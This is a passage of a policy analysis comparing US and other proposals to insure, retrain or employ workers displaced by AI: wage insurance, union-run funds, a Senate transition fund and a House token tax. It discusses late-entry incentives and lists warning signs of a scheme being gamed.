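Anthropic proposes that the government pay for wage insurance, based on evidence that the American version recovered its costs. It mentions new taxes only at the third level of its proposal, where it lists higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possibilities but does not yet recommend any. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how governments tax it, though it says it is willing to pay its "fair share".

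### Insurance that covers more people

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting workers choose between their state's unemployment insurance fund and one run by a union or another certified worker organisation. The organisation would pay benefits to displaced workers, match them with jobs and arrange retraining. Employers and workers would finance the funds through payroll contributions, with federal subsidies on top, and a fund could charge more for extra services.

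The 52-year-old would receive unemployment benefit on the same terms as any other member. The plan has no separate payment for losses to AI, so it needs neither the cause test nor the list of occupations. PERI's *Solidarity Insurance*, a fuller version of the idea from a research institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, also suggests model state laws that would cover more people who quit. This matters more than a cut-off date to an adjuster weighing an outside offer, because she would no longer have to wait for a layoff to be eligible. PERI would pay for the wider benefits with modest increases in employers' payroll taxes.

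Letting workers choose their fund creates a selection problem. If the union fund offers better retraining, adjusters and others who expect to need it will join, and people in safe jobs will stay with the state. Hertel-Fernandez would have the state transfer enough money to cover the union fund's benefits, which protects the fund but leaves the state with the loss. A union that recruits through the fund might also want late entrants to qualify, since a larger membership has more influence. But a union that covers several occupations can keep members who move between them, so it has less reason to preserve any one occupation.

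AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) would deal with selection by making everyone join, including freelancers. Companies that use more AI would pay more into the fund, and recipients who earned over, say, $400,000 a year within five years would repay some of their benefits. Benefits would be larger or last longer for people with poor job prospects. This helps those with the greatest need, but it also promises the most to people in collapsing occupations. The article doesn't discuss late entry or give benefit levels.

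Compulsory contributions alone don't deter late entrants. Suppose everyone pays 1% of their wages for cover of $40,000. The adjuster who faces a 40% chance of displacement within three years pays $1,800 for protection worth $16,000. A nurse on the same salary pays the same for protection she will probably never use. Charging adjusters the full $16,000 would remove the incentive to enter the occupation, but incumbents who trained before anyone knew of the risk would have to pay it too.

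A scheme could instead require several years of contributions before workers can claim in full. This treats people who move between declining occupations better than an occupational cut-off date does, because a call-centre worker's contributions still count when she becomes an adjuster. But a nurse with twenty years of contributions could become an adjuster at the last minute and claim in full. The insurer could calculate her benefit from her pay on a past date, which would limit what she gains by moving.

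These questions apply to any insurance plan for AI displacement, including Litan's (2026) for Brookings, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Litan estimates the cost of a strategy to protect workers from disruption by AI, and any such estimate depends on who can still join after the risk is known. In the worked scheme, the rule on late entry alone changes the cost by $1.2 billion, before counting anyone who changes their behavior because compensation is promised.

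Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. In research on trade adjustment published in March, the centre concluded that help for workers displaced by AI should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers choose their own next step.

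A scheme with a cut-off date can pay people quickly if employers have already filed their staff lists, whereas one that tests whether AI caused each job loss usually can't. But a cut-off date makes it harder to match the scale of the disruption. In the worked scheme, 30,000 of the 130,000 people who lose their jobs get nothing, and they would depend on the wider cover that Leibenluft prefers.

### Training and public jobs

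In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act*, a bill to create a temporary fund for training workers and moving them into stable jobs. Workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of their difficulties. The Secretary of Labor would decide which groups get priority, using indicators such as unemployment claims, wage records, trends in entry-level hiring and exposure to AI.

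Priority groups include displaced workers, people whose hours or earnings have fallen substantially, and recent graduates and entry-level workers who face declining hiring. The definition of "worker" includes students, and few proposals do more for young people whom employers never hired. This approach is almost the reverse of a cut-off date. The 52-year-old could qualify, as could someone who had joined her department a week earlier.

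Late entry does less harm under the bill because the fund would mostly pay for courses, credentials and support during a move, which people use to leave. But employers could also receive grants for retaining workers, which might keep adjusters in their jobs longer than the work justifies. The bill would require employers receiving these grants to have a plan to retain workers, redeploy them or help them leave, and it would allow misused money to be recovered.

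The U.S. Senate bill would also pay states to collect job titles, hours and work locations along with the wage records that employers already send them. If states did this before a government announced any cash scheme, officials could check who was an adjuster on the cut-off date without relying on old staff lists. Of all the provisions in the proposals, this may be the most useful for controlling late entry, although that isn't its purpose.

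The money would come from a charge tied to AI infrastructure, not a tax on AI use. Congress would still have to approve the spending through appropriations acts, so workers couldn't count on a fixed entitlement.

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 6 August. The bill would tax AI tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. Large AI companies would pay the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliated companies (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise when unemployment exceeded 5%.

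A new Work Protection Administration would use the revenue to fund jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, grant recipients would have to hire adults for at least 30 hours a week, with health cover comparable to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Permanent full-time jobs would get priority. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could go to training.

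The bill would not give anyone a payment for having lost a job to AI, so nobody would have a reason to become an adjuster to collect one. Anyone could apply for the new jobs, including the 52-year-old and a graduate who had never worked, but an adjuster with twenty years' experience would get no more than either of them. The bill offers little to someone whose claim rests on having trained in good faith, unless one of the new jobs suits her.

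In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), an announcement from Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth argues that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong, and will be needed if they are right. Her argument holds if AI revenue and job losses grow together, but they may not. Firms can buy a great deal of AI to assist workers, and a cheap model can replace a department without generating much revenue. A 3% tax would need about $36 billion of taxable revenue a year to cover the worked scheme's $3.2 billion over three years, and that scheme covers only one occupation, while the fund is meant for the whole economy.

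Other members of Congress want to tax the industry in different ways. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax and changes to the taxation of data centres, with some of the revenue going to workers displaced by AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on the energy that data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares for the public. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would instead give companies a tax credit for 30% of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year, which could help incumbent workers before they lose their jobs.

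The table sets the more detailed plans side by side.

| Proposal | Who qualifies | What it provides | How long | Who pays | Late entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance, Horwitz and Moller | Older workers who take lower-paid jobs because of AI | Part of the wage gap | "Temporary" | Taxpayers with large investment incomes | Not mentioned |
| Three-level framework, Anthropic | Displaced workers, and jobless new entrants when unemployment is high | Wage insurance, unemployment benefit, accounts | Longer as unemployment rises | Government at first, possible new taxes later | No rule |
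| Worker choice funds, Hertel-Fernandez | Unemployed workers who choose a union-run fund | Benefits, job matching, training | Part of the unemployment insurance system | Employers, workers and federal subsidies | No separate AI payment to attract entrants |
| Displacement insurance, AI Frontiers | Workers displaced by AI, including freelancers | Cash and retraining | Varies with the worker's prospects | Workers, and firms according to their AI use | Not mentioned |
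| Transition fund, U.S. Senate | Priority groups, including recent graduates | Training and help with moving jobs | Temporary fund | A charge tied to AI infrastructure | New entrants can have priority |
| Token tax, U.S. House | Adults hired into the new jobs | Public-interest jobs, some training | Permanent jobs preferred | Large AI companies | No payment for job loss |

None of the plans in the table uses a cut-off date or a service rule. This is reasonable for the two that create jobs and training. The wage insurance plans have a greater need for such a rule if their payments grow. With payments capped at $10,000 over two years, compensating late entrants is a minor expense, but Anthropic would raise the caps and lengthen the payments in a severe slump, when threatened occupations would be easiest to identify. A government could record people's jobs and pay now, and decide later whether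 to use the records.

### Warning signs in a running scheme

Officials can spot late entry or induced staying only if they know what was normal before the announcement. They need at least two or three years of earlier figures for the occupation and for similar ones that the scheme doesn't cover. These are the signs to look for, with the comparisons that make each one meaningful:

- **Recruitment rises after the announcement.** Suppose insurers hired 10,000 adjusters in a normal year and 11,200 in the year after. If hiring in similar office jobs rose by 9%, the excess is about 300 people, not 1,200. Course enrolments, licence applications and job applications may rise first, and may rise even when employers hire nobody extra.
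- **Few people leave.** Canada's cod programme lost far fewer claimants than the government had forecast. Resignations also fall whenever jobs are scarce, so officials should compare adjusters who have large claims with those who have small ones. If only the first group has stopped resigning, the payment is the likely reason.
- **Claims bunch at a service threshold.** With the worked scheme's 100,000 adjusters, there should be about 420 claims for each month of service. If a rule requires five years, and 700 claims fall in the month just above the line and 140 in the month just below, about 280 people have probably moved a date across it, or an employer has timed their layoffs. Under the eight-year taper each month is worth only about $420, so bunching there would more likely point to poor records.
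- **Starting pay falls relative to similar jobs.** Employers may be hiring temporary staff who accept less because they expect compensation. This should not happen if the cut-off date is in the past and applicants believe in it.
- **The number of adjusters grows but the number of claims handled doesn't.** An insurer may have changed people's job titles to bring them into the scheme. The list of staff at the cut-off date will catch most of these cases.
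- **Claimants return quickly to their old pay, or to the same site.** A few will always be lucky. If a large share of one employer's claimants are working for its contractor within three months, officials should treat the layoffs as a way of collecting public money.
- **Cash payments use up the training budget.** This happened in Canada's cod programme. By the time it shows in the accounts, the people still claiming have lost the help most likely to move them on.
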